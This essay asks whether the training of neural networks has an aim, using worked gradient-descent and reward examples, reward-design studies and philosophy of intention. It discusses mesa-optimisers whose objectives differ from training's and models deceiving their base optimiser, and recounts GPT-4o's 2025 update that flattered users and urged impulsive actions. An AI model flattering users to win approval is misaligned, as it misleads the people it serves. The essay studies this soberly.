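# Does the training of a neural network have an aim of its own?

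## Training a model and running it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large network has billions of them. To set the weights, developers start with more or less random values and run a program that feeds the network data, scores how bad its outputs are, changes the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. This program is the training process. Inference is running the network on new inputs afterwards, normally with the weights fixed.

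Questions about goals in AI are usually about the finished network, such as whether a chatbot wants anything, but we can also ask whether the training process that produced it has an aim. Training has a direction, in that the score tends to improve, and engineers often describe it as "trying" to lower an error. Whether it has an aim in any sense that bears on agency or intent depends on what training does at each step and on what we mean by "aim".

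### A model with one weight

Take the model y = wx and two data points: an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. The developer first picks a loss, a number that scores how bad the model's outputs are on the data. A common choice is the mean squared error, which takes the gap between the output and the right answer at each point, squares it, and averages the squares:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

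The loss is 10 when w is 0, and it vanishes when w is 2. With one weight, a line of algebra finds that minimum. With billions of weights there is no such shortcut, and training relies instead on the gradient, the slope of the loss at the current weight. In this case the gradient is 5(w − 2). At w = 0 it is −10, which means that raising w lowers the loss, and steeply. An update rule turns the gradient into a change of the weight. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves the weight against the slope:

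new w = w − 0.1 × 5(w − 2)

The 0.1 is the step size, which the developer also picks. From a start at 0, three steps go as follows.

| Steps taken | w | Loss | Gradient | Next change to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 | none: training stops |

Each step halves the distance to 2 because the step size is 0.1. With a step size of 0.4, the weight would alternate between 0 and 4 forever.

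Suppose the developer keeps w = 1.75 and runs the model on a new input, 3. The computer multiplies 1.75 by 3 and outputs 5.25. A closer fit to the data would give 6, but three training steps were not quite enough to reach it. The computer does not calculate a loss or a gradient during the run, and w stays at 1.75 however many times the model runs. Only the training program uses the data points, the loss and the update rule, so the developer could delete them without changing the model's outputs.

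The developer also wrote the training objective. If they had typed 6 instead of 4 for the second point, the same loop and update rule would have moved the weight toward 2.8.

### The same loop in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual stages of training: pre-training on a huge body of text, supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, and a further stage that often uses reinforcement learning.

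Next-token prediction is the standard objective for pre-training, as *RLP* (2025) notes. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. An update that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to 0.69. Developers write this formula and choose the texts. The tokens counted as correct are the ones that millions of other people wrote, for their own reasons.

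A real network is a long chain of simple functions, and a weight near the start affects the loss only through the functions that come after it. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights together by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its output is v × (u × x), with x = 1, u = 0.5, v = 3 and a right answer of 2. The output is 1.5, which is 0.5 too low, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × −0.5 = −1. The weight v multiplies 0.5, so its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. To get the gradient for u, backpropagation carries the −1 back through v, which gives −1 × 3 = −3. Backpropagation computes only these gradients, and the update rule sets how far each weight moves.

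Computing the loss over a large corpus before every step would take far too long, so the program draws a small random batch of examples and uses the gradient of the loss on that batch to update the weights. This is called stochastic gradient descent. In the line-fitting case, a batch could be a single point. From w = 0, the point (1, 2) gives a gradient of −4 and moves the weight to 0.4, while the point (2, 4) gives a gradient of −16 and moves it to 1.6. The two gradients average to −10, the gradient of the full loss, so the steps are right on average, though any one of them may be too short or too long. Large runs commonly use a refinement called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. During pre-training the computer therefore stores the weights, these averages and the text, and each step changes the weights and the averages.

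Fine-tuning uses the same training procedure with different data. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. The people who write or select those responses therefore strongly influence the objective.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and the score (the reward) is used to adjust the weights. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the feedback concerns how useful or correct the model's own answer was, and the model isn't given a right answer to copy. The model is called a policy, which means a rule that maps situations to actions. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only once the answer is complete. Every round of training includes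 inference, because the model has to produce answers before they can be scored.

A policy gradient is the usual way to turn rewards into weight changes. In its simplest form, an algorithm with the name REINFORCE, the rule is:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that same output more likely. Suppose a tiny policy has one weight, θ, and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and answer B otherwise. At θ = 0 the two are equally likely. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If the policy produces A, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so a step of size 1 moves θ to 0.5 and raises the probability of A to 0.62. If it produces B, the zero reward leaves θ unchanged. Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward,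 so that answers below the average become less likely. The update uses only the reward's value, not its slope, so the reward can come from a human verdict or a test that code either passes or fails.

The appendix to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) lists the settings the researchers chose for a small run of this kind. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on half of a set of school mathematics problems, using next-token prediction, batches of 256 and a variant of Adam. They then switched to reinforcement learning on the other half, with groups of 32 sampled answers. The reward gave 5 points for marking off an answer, 5 for marking off the reasoning, 20 if the correct answer appeared in part of the response, and 100 if it was in the proper place.

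Yang and colleagues sort rewards by their source. Some are rules, as in the run above. Others come from a reward model, a second network that scores new answers after developers train it on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. The judge may be a person or another AI system, and one method in the survey uses an earlier version of the model being trained. In the third kind, a language model grades the answers directly. Developers choose the arrangement in all these cases, but with a learned reward model no person writes the score that a given answer receives. The computer must store the reward model alongside the policy, and the reward model's weights usually stay fixed while the policy trains.

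Once a company deploys the result, the model produces a token, the system appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The text grows and the weights stay as they were. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction influences later answers because it is now part of the input. (Some systems do go on changing their weights in use, which blurs the line.)

### Optimisers and what they produce

Much of the later writing on AI safety takes its terms for these two levels from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base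 optimiser, and they call the loss or reward it optimises the base objective.

A trained network need not be an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Likewise, an ordinary image classifier runs no search, and neither does the line model, which only multiplies by 1.75. However, a network could come to contain a procedure that predicts the results of several plans and selects the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and use "mesa-objective" for the criterion that guides its search. They illustrate what one might look like with TreeQN, a game-playing system whose designers built a tree search into it. They are concerned that training might produce something similar without any designer intending it, and with a mesa-objective that differs from the base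 objective.

Hubinger and colleagues also separate a system's "purpose", which is what it is optimised to do, from its "goal", which is what it optimises for. All AI systems have a purpose, but only some have a goal. Taken literally, these definitions give gradient descent a goal too, because it is an optimiser and it optimises for low loss. But Hubinger and colleagues say they generally think of the base optimiser as a straightforward optimisation algorithm, not as an intelligent agent. "Search" is also a generous word for gradient descent, which only uses the slope of the loss at the current weights. So the vocabulary helps keep the two levels apart, but calling training an optimiser does not by itself show that it has an aim.

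### Four senses of "aim"

People speak of the aim of a thermostat, a heart and a person, and they do not mean the same thing each time. Four senses matter for the argument about training:

- Aim as tendency: a system moves towards certain end states and returns to that course when something disturbs it.
- Aim as adaptation: a system would behave differently if its behaviour had different consequences.
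- Aim as function: a thing is for an end because selection or learning favoured it for serving that end.
- Aim as intention: a system represents an end and acts because it takes the act to bring that end about.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window for a while, the heating brings the room back to 20, which is an example of tendency. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early text of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by its own error, the gap between the system's current state and the final state. Their example of a purposeful machine was a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock does not qualify because, although people make it for a purpose, its movement does not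 tend towards a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at inputs and outputs, whereas Hubinger and colleagues look for a search inside the system.

The thermostat does worse on adaptation. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it on in the cold, and the room gets colder still. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Whether they count the thermostat as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. They conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would probably have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater.

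A thing's function depends on why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, and it needs no idea of blood to have that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. *Function and Teleology* points out that windscreen wipers also fit this analysis, since manufacturers put them on cars because they clear water. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tie biological function more closely to a history of natural selection. Some accounts extend it to what an organism acquires within its own lifetime, such as antibodies to a new infection, and this extension matters most for learned weights. One attraction of such accounts is that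 they allow for malfunction, since a damaged heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

Suppose a person feels cold and lights the stove to warm the room. Her goal is a warm room, and she lights the stove because she thinks it will achieve that. She also passes the test of adaptation, because if she knew the stove was out of fuel, she would fetch a coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes one view of intention as orthodox. In its simplest version, to do one thing with the intention of doing another is to intend that the first promote or constitute the second. Donald Davidson's early account explained intention through a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intention is a mental state, so the definition of intention in the list above is contested.

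If the weight in the line-fitting loop is changed from 1.75 to 5 in the middle of training, the next three steps bring it to 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375. In this small case, at least, the loop has the tendency. It would be strange to credit it with an intention, since nothing in it represents a later state in which w is 2 and the present step as a way of getting there. Whether the loop adapts is harder to judge. When the developer changes a data point from 4 to 6, the weight moves toward 2.8. One can describe this as a system responding to a change in how its outputs are scored, or as a person giving a calculator a different sum.

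Two people can agree about all of this and still disagree about whether training has an aim that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, so anyone who holds it will look for intention before speaking of agency. Other philosophers recognise more basic kinds of agency that require no mental representation, and for them a weaker sense of aim may be enough. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. On the instrumentalist view, which the entry draws from Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe them when doing so helps to make successful predictions, while realists also require the right internal states. The dispute about training is therefore partly factual, about which of the four senses of "aim" training meets, and partly about what one wants the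 word for. A tendency may be all one needs to know to predict where a process will end up when something pushes it, but it does little to settle whether anyone or anything intended the outcome.

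## The view that training is a tool and the aims are its makers'

The most deflationary view is that training aims at nothing. On this view, a training run is arithmetic that people use to get a network they want, and talk of what training is "trying" to do is shorthand for what they are trying to do with it. Someone who holds this view can accept that the weight in the line-fitting loop returns to 2 after a disturbance. A marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl, and nobody infers agency or intent from that.

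### What the update rule contains

The best evidence for the view is the update rule. The line-fitting program needs only the gradient at the current weight. It doesn't need the loss value, which developers print to monitor the run. It also doesn't predict where several possible changes would lead and choose the best one.

If the developer sets the step size to 0.5, the weight w jumps from 0 to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, while the loss climbs from 10 to about 23, 51 and 114. A person who wanted a low loss and saw these numbers would take shorter steps, but the program keeps applying the same formula until the numbers are too large for the computer to store. Some training programs do check the loss and shorten the step when it rises, but only because a programmer wrote that check to serve her own purposes.

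The same program will run just as well on a useless loss. A developer could replace the right answers with digits from a phone book, or type a plus instead of a minus so that every step raises the loss. We would call the wrong sign a bug only because the developer wanted something else, since nothing in the training loop marks it as an error.

This indifference is weaker evidence than the lack of foresight, since people take up pointless ends too and we don't conclude that they have no aims. It does show that an update rule can't have an aim by itself, so any aim must belong to the rule together with a particular loss. The loss is written in the program as a formula, which is all the representation of an objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. The defender of the tool view has to reply that storing a formula is different from having an end, just as a spreadsheet can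 contain a formula for profit without wanting money. That seems right, but the reply depends heavily on what "having an end" involves.

### Reward as a signal that shapes the network

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because its vocabulary suggests purpose. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, defines it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that such wording misleads people, and that it had misled him throughout his doctorate on the theory of the subject. Part of his essay concerns what trained models will come to value, but the relevant part here is his claim that reward itself is not a kind of utility function.

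A utility function represents how good each outcome is compared with the others. On Turner's account, reward changes the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so builds up the routines that produce them. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting trash and grabbing it, so Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" rather than reading each press as a statement that tidiness is good. He thinks something similar is true of loss signals.

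The tiny REINFORCE policy with one weight, θ, shows how a reward as a statement of what is good differs from a reward as a training signal. Suppose we add 10 to both rewards, so that answer A earns 11 instead of 1 and answer B earns 10 instead of 0. A is still better than B by 1, but the training signal has changed a lot. Under the old rewards, producing B left θ unchanged. Under the new ones, producing B moves θ by 10 × −0.5 = −5, and the probability of A, the better answer, falls from one half to under 1%.

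Averaged over both answers, however, the two reward schemes give the same change in θ, +0.25, and this average is the slope of the expected reward. So although reward acts on the network as a multiplier, the rule built around it does, on average, move θ towards higher reward. Turner's argument shows that a reward need not describe anyone's preferences, but not that "maximising reward" misdescribes the direction of training.

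Turner seems to have softened his view somewhat. In the version of the essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In the version on his own website, turntrout, he now draws the milder conclusion that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values.

Several people pressed Turner in the comments. Evan Hubinger replied that developers often do structure reward functions as objectives. He added that one could build a reward maximiser directly with an idealised agent such as AIXI, a theoretical system that chooses the actions it calculates will bring the most reward. Turner accepts AIXI as an exception but doesn't expect real systems to work that way. Another commenter suggested distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, so that the algorithm would still have a target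 even if the policy never adopted it. Someone who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "base optimiser" came closer to Turner's view. He wrote that it is purely a choice of metaphor to describe the base optimiser as "trying" to achieve an objective and failing because a model deceives it. That helps the tool view, since even the inventors of the best-known vocabulary for training as a goal-directed process can use it without holding that training has a goal.

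One reply to Turner is that reward is an optimisation target after all, but for capabilities researchers, the people who design more powerful learning methods. They work hard to find methods that produce high-scoring policies. But they don't want a high score for its own sake. It isn't very difficult to write a bot by hand that beats a particular Atari game, and few researchers would find it interesting. They want methods that need little computing power and data, and that work on many games without redesign. They use the reward in any one game to check whether they have succeeded.

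### How experts choose a reward

If the written reward is a means, we should expect people to change it when it fails to give them what they want. Sutton and Barto advise against this in their textbook. They say the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and leave out how to achieve it, which suggests writing down the task and leaving the reward alone. But when Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

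They then watched 30 people do it. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states, knowing that Booth and colleagues would score the agent on the task and not on the reward.

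One participant's choice shows how the two can come apart:

| State of the agent | Task score per step | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states from worst to best, but rewards add up over time, so the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step. Going to the food could earn a higher reward, but if the agent gets thirsty on the way, it loses a point for each step back to the water.

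Such mistakes were common. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy did the task when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% submitted one that worked for every layout. Most (83%) reasoned at some point by rating how good each state was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each, and 97% rewarded something besides the task itself, although every available algorithm could have learned from the task score alone.

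Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that works well for one learner works well for others. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (the rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). Changing the learning algorithm, which they tested with 107 functions, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. How well a reward function works therefore depends partly on the learner, as it does for the step size. They recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

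In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) draws a parallel distinction for animals and people. Standard reinforcement learning, he says, uses one number both to update the learner and to define its goal. He argues that in natural agents the reward signal is only evidence about what is valuable, just as light on the retina is evidence about distance. A sweet taste, for example, can mislead someone whose deeper interest is in eating healthily. His proposal is about minds and does not directly cover training runs, but it helps show how a signal can update a learner without being the learner's goal.

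The study fits the tool view well. Participants judged the written reward against the task and adjusted it until the agent did better. If the reward had been what they wanted, they would have had no standard by which to revise it. But this was one toy problem, and Booth and colleagues supplied the task score. In real projects, people may work out what they want partly by watching what a reward produces. Evidence that designers have aims beyond the written objective also can't show that training has no aim of its own.

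### What it takes to intend something

To show that only the makers have aims, the view needs conditions for having an aim that people meet and training doesn't. Most accounts of intention include three: a represented end, a belief about what would bring it about, and action guided by both. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, stresses planning. A person who intends to spend August in Rome has settled where she will be, so she looks for a flight and turns down a job that would keep her at home. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define the end and the belief mathematically. Their agent has a utility function, which represents what it wants, and a probability distribution over causal models, which represents what it thinks its actions would do. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have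 acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this into a test. An agent that does a intends outcome o if some other action a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been guaranteed to bring about o as well:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with o guaranteed

(When an agent acts for several reasons at once, one guarantees the smallest set of outcomes that makes a′ as good.) They illustrate the test with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the garage 60, and he would pay 10 to spare the car. Burning the garage then gives him 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would give him 100, so he wouldn't light the fire. He therefore intends to collect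 the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would give him −10, so he would still light the fire. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

Lawyers call the first kind of intent direct. Indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane to claim insurance on it. Ward and colleagues' test captures only direct intent, so a court can still hold someone who fails it responsible for what he did.

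A means counts as intended even when the agent takes no pleasure in it. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The person who pulls the lever would be just as willing to pull it if the side track were empty, so she doesn't intend his death. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main one, and only hitting the man stops the trolley, so she intends to hit him. Whether she also intends to kill him depends, for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on whether the causal model treats the collision and the death as separate events. They accept that what someone intends can depend on how the situation is modeled.

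Beliefs matter as well. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know it was his uncle.

We can apply the test to the line-fitting loop. Suppose the developer has arranged for another program to set the weight w to 2 at the end of the run, whatever the loop does. An agent that wanted w to be 2 would have no reason to take the steps. The loop still takes them, because the formula doesn't include the future overwriting. If the developer instead sets w to 2 immediately, the gradient is zero and the loop stops changing it. This difference is roughly what we should expect from something with no beliefs about the future.

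The second half of that result should worry the defender a little. Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural definition for systems whose beliefs we can't inspect, on which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome. They admit that this definition applies to a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent. It can give the wrong answer even for capable systems. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added words may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or weigh harmlessness more heavily. With training, we don't need to guess from behaviour, because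 we can inspect the code of the update rule, and we find no beliefs about consequences there.

### Who intended the flattery?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its account says the update "aimed to please the user" in ways that "were not intended", which attributes to the update an aim that no one at the company admits to having had.

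OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the company's purpose for ChatGPT, which is to help people explore ideas and make decisions. It adds that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. OpenAI also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A post on its forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that in the GPT-4o update it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

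If someone had guaranteed that users would get flattery with or without the update, the staff would have had no reason to drop it. If someone had guaranteed them a more helpful ChatGPT by other means, they could have skipped the update. So on Ward and colleagues' test, they probably intended the helpfulness and not the flattery. The company has an obvious interest in saying that it didn't intend the flattery, but its conduct supports the claim. It withdrew the update within days and planned to change its training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

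It is harder to say whether flattery was an intended means. The staff presumably wanted better ratings, and flattery is one way to get them, much as hitting the man is the way to stop the trolley on the loop. But the person at the lever knows about the man and counts on the collision. Flattery was an intended means only if the staff likewise saw that the model would win approval by flattering people, and relied on that. If they saw only a risk of flattery and went ahead, it was a foreseen side effect, and whether it falls under indirect intent depends on how certain it looked to them. The statement that it was "not intended" doesn't establish what anyone foresaw.

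The users who pressed thumbs-up are unlikely to have intended the flattery either. Each judged an answer, and hardly any can have meant to change how the model spoke to everyone else. They resemble the fishermen in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, who each take a normal catch and together destroy the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish blame from intention. Someone can be at fault for an outcome he didn't intend if he could have acted differently without unreasonable sacrifice, and a group can bear nearly full blame for a result to which each member contributed little. So someone who holds the tool view can say that nobody directly intended the flattery and still blame OpenAI. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly likened OpenAI's longer account of the episode to the report that engineers write after an outage, except that the fault lay in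 a chatbot's personality.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider means it for. In GPT-4o's case, higher ratings would be close to an objective, and helping people make decisions would be part of the purpose. This distinction fits the tool view only in part, because although the purpose belongs to the provider, the guidelines also allow for implicit objectives, which nobody wrote down and which arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The definition determines which products the law covers, but it doesn't settle whether such objectives are aims in any deeper sense.

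### Results that no developer had in mind

The flattery is also the best evidence for critics of the tool view. Neither OpenAI's staff nor the users asked for it, yet training produced it reliably enough for people to notice within days. The grid agent that drinks forever instead of eating is a smaller example. In both cases, even a full list of what the makers wanted doesn't explain why the system came out as it did, so we have to mention what training favours. If training favours something that none of its makers wanted, it may seem to have a direction of its own.

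People who hold the tool view answer by comparing training to a sieve, which sorts gravel without wanting to. The person shaking it doesn't choose which stones fall through and may be surprised by what ends up in the tray. The mesh and the mixture of stones explain the result. Likewise, the ratings and the range of things the network could learn explain why the flattery appeared. The makers' aims explain why they trained the network at all and why they used those ratings.

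This reply succeeds against the inference from surprising results to intention, because many processes without a mind have results that surprise the people who start them. It also shows why appealing to "the makers' aims" can explain little in practice. When a reward model scores the answers and another AI system helped to train that reward model, the people in charge may have only a loose idea of what they have asked for, which is compatible with the view that the aims are theirs.

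The comparison with a sieve describes training less well. A sieve separates stones that were already in the heap, while a training run can build abilities that the network didn't have at the start. A person shakes a sieve the same way however badly the sorting is going, but the size and direction of a training step depend on how wrong the outputs still are. Rosenblueth and colleagues regarded such control by error as the mark of purposeful behaviour.

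## The view that correcting towards a target is aim enough

Someone can accept that an update rule has no foresight or beliefs and still hold that training has an aim. On this view, requiring intentions is too strict, because a tendency towards a target is already an aim, if only in a minimal sense.

### Purpose as feedback

This idea comes from the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which grew out of war work by Wiener and Bigelow. They had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, or control by error.

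This makes goals somewhat less mysterious. With feedback, the torpedo turns because of its present error. The line-fitting loop also responds to its present error, since its gradient, 5(w − 2), is five times the error in w. Neither needs a cause that comes after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had fallen into discredit mainly because people took it to require such a cause.

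They also divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Gradient descent responds to the slope at the current weights, so its behaviour is non-predictive, like the amoeba's.

Their paper also bears on the tool view's point that the line-fitting loop keeps taking steps that are too long, even as the loss climbs. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-following machine that fails in the same way. It overshoots, gets a stronger signal from the other side and swings back harder. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth, and the water spills. He plainly means to drink, so growing errors don't prove that a system has no purpose. However, we have other evidence of the patient's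 purpose, while the only evidence of the loop's purpose was that it corrected its errors.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the account defines behaviour so broadly that a motionless object exhibits it whenever other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. But in 1943 they had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and had admitted that these words were vague.

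### How improbable is the result?

Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), tried to put a number on how strongly a process steers towards a goal. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, find what share of them are at least as good as the one the process reached, and then calculate:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose that in the line-fitting case every w from 0 to 4 is equally likely by chance, and that values closer to 2 are better. The starting value, 0, scores no bits, because every value in the range is at least as good. After three steps w is 1.75. Only the values from 1.75 to 2.25 do at least as well, and they make up an eighth of the range, so the score is 3 bits. Each step halves the distance to 2, which adds one bit.

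The result depends heavily on what we count as chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution over outcomes, which it interprets as what we would expect without the action. If we make the range 1,024 times as wide, still centred on 2, w = 1.75 scores 13 bits, but w = 0 now scores 10 bits before training starts. On a continuous range, an exact hit scores infinitely many bits, as *draft introduction to optimization* points out.

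The measure also leaves out how the process reached its result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that it doesn't count trials. A program that draws random numbers until one lands between 1.75 and 2.25 would score at least 3 bits without correcting anything.

Yudkowsky has a separate test for when talk of optimisation is useful. It helps when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. We can work out every step of the line-fitting loop, so we don't need to mention an aim there either. In a large training run, nobody can forecast how billions of weights will change over random batches, but engineers can predict with some confidence that the loss will fall. By this test, we have more reason to ascribe an aim to a large run than to a small one, even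 if both use the same update rule. But Yudkowsky calls the test epistemic, meaning that it concerns what the observer knows. He adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to ascribe aims to humans either.

### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint identifies optimisation by what happens after a disturbance rather than by how improbable the result is. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes whatever causes this movement. A building site counts if we include the builders, their food and their bricks, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes at night. Billiard balls in motion don't count, because if someone moves one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

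He compares such systems in three ways:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- Duality is how cleanly it divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that gets optimised. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly. A tree doesn't, although it grows towards its full size and can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give it a different target and leave it still an optimising system. A few changes to the robot's memory would make it put the vase somewhere else.

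Flint doesn't require an intention, and he thinks we look for one because we project our picture of our own minds onto the world. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defends a similar view in the philosophy of biology. Following Ernest Nagel, it says that all goal-directed things share persistence, which is returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is finding that path from different starting points.

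### Disturbing a square-root program

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2, about 1.414, by gradient descent on the loss (x² − 2)². The gradient is 4x(x² − 2). From an estimate of 1, with a step size of 0.05, the first three steps give 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393. Flint points out that most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites one of their variables while it is in use. He says this program still converges on the square root of 2 after someone overwrites its estimate.

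He uses a step size of 0.001, and he says the first guess can be any number whatsoever. The arithmetic is less generous:

| Intervention | Step size | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the estimate with 3 | 0.001 | 2.916, then gradually down to 1.414 |
| Overwrite it with 3 | 0.05 | −1.2, then on to −1.414 |
| Overwrite it with 4 | 0.05 | −7.2, then 64.6, then ever larger numbers |
| Overwrite it with 30 | 0.001 | −77.8, then ever larger numbers |
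| Start it at 0 | either | 0 forever |

The first result is the recovery that the view needs. But plain gradient descent keeps no record of earlier estimates, so overwriting the estimate with 3 is the same as starting at 3, and persistence adds nothing to plasticity. A review posted under Flint's essay similarly argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because the tendency has to continue as long as a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin. Persistence and plasticity can differ in a run that uses Adam, because Adam's running averages survive when someone overwrites the weights.

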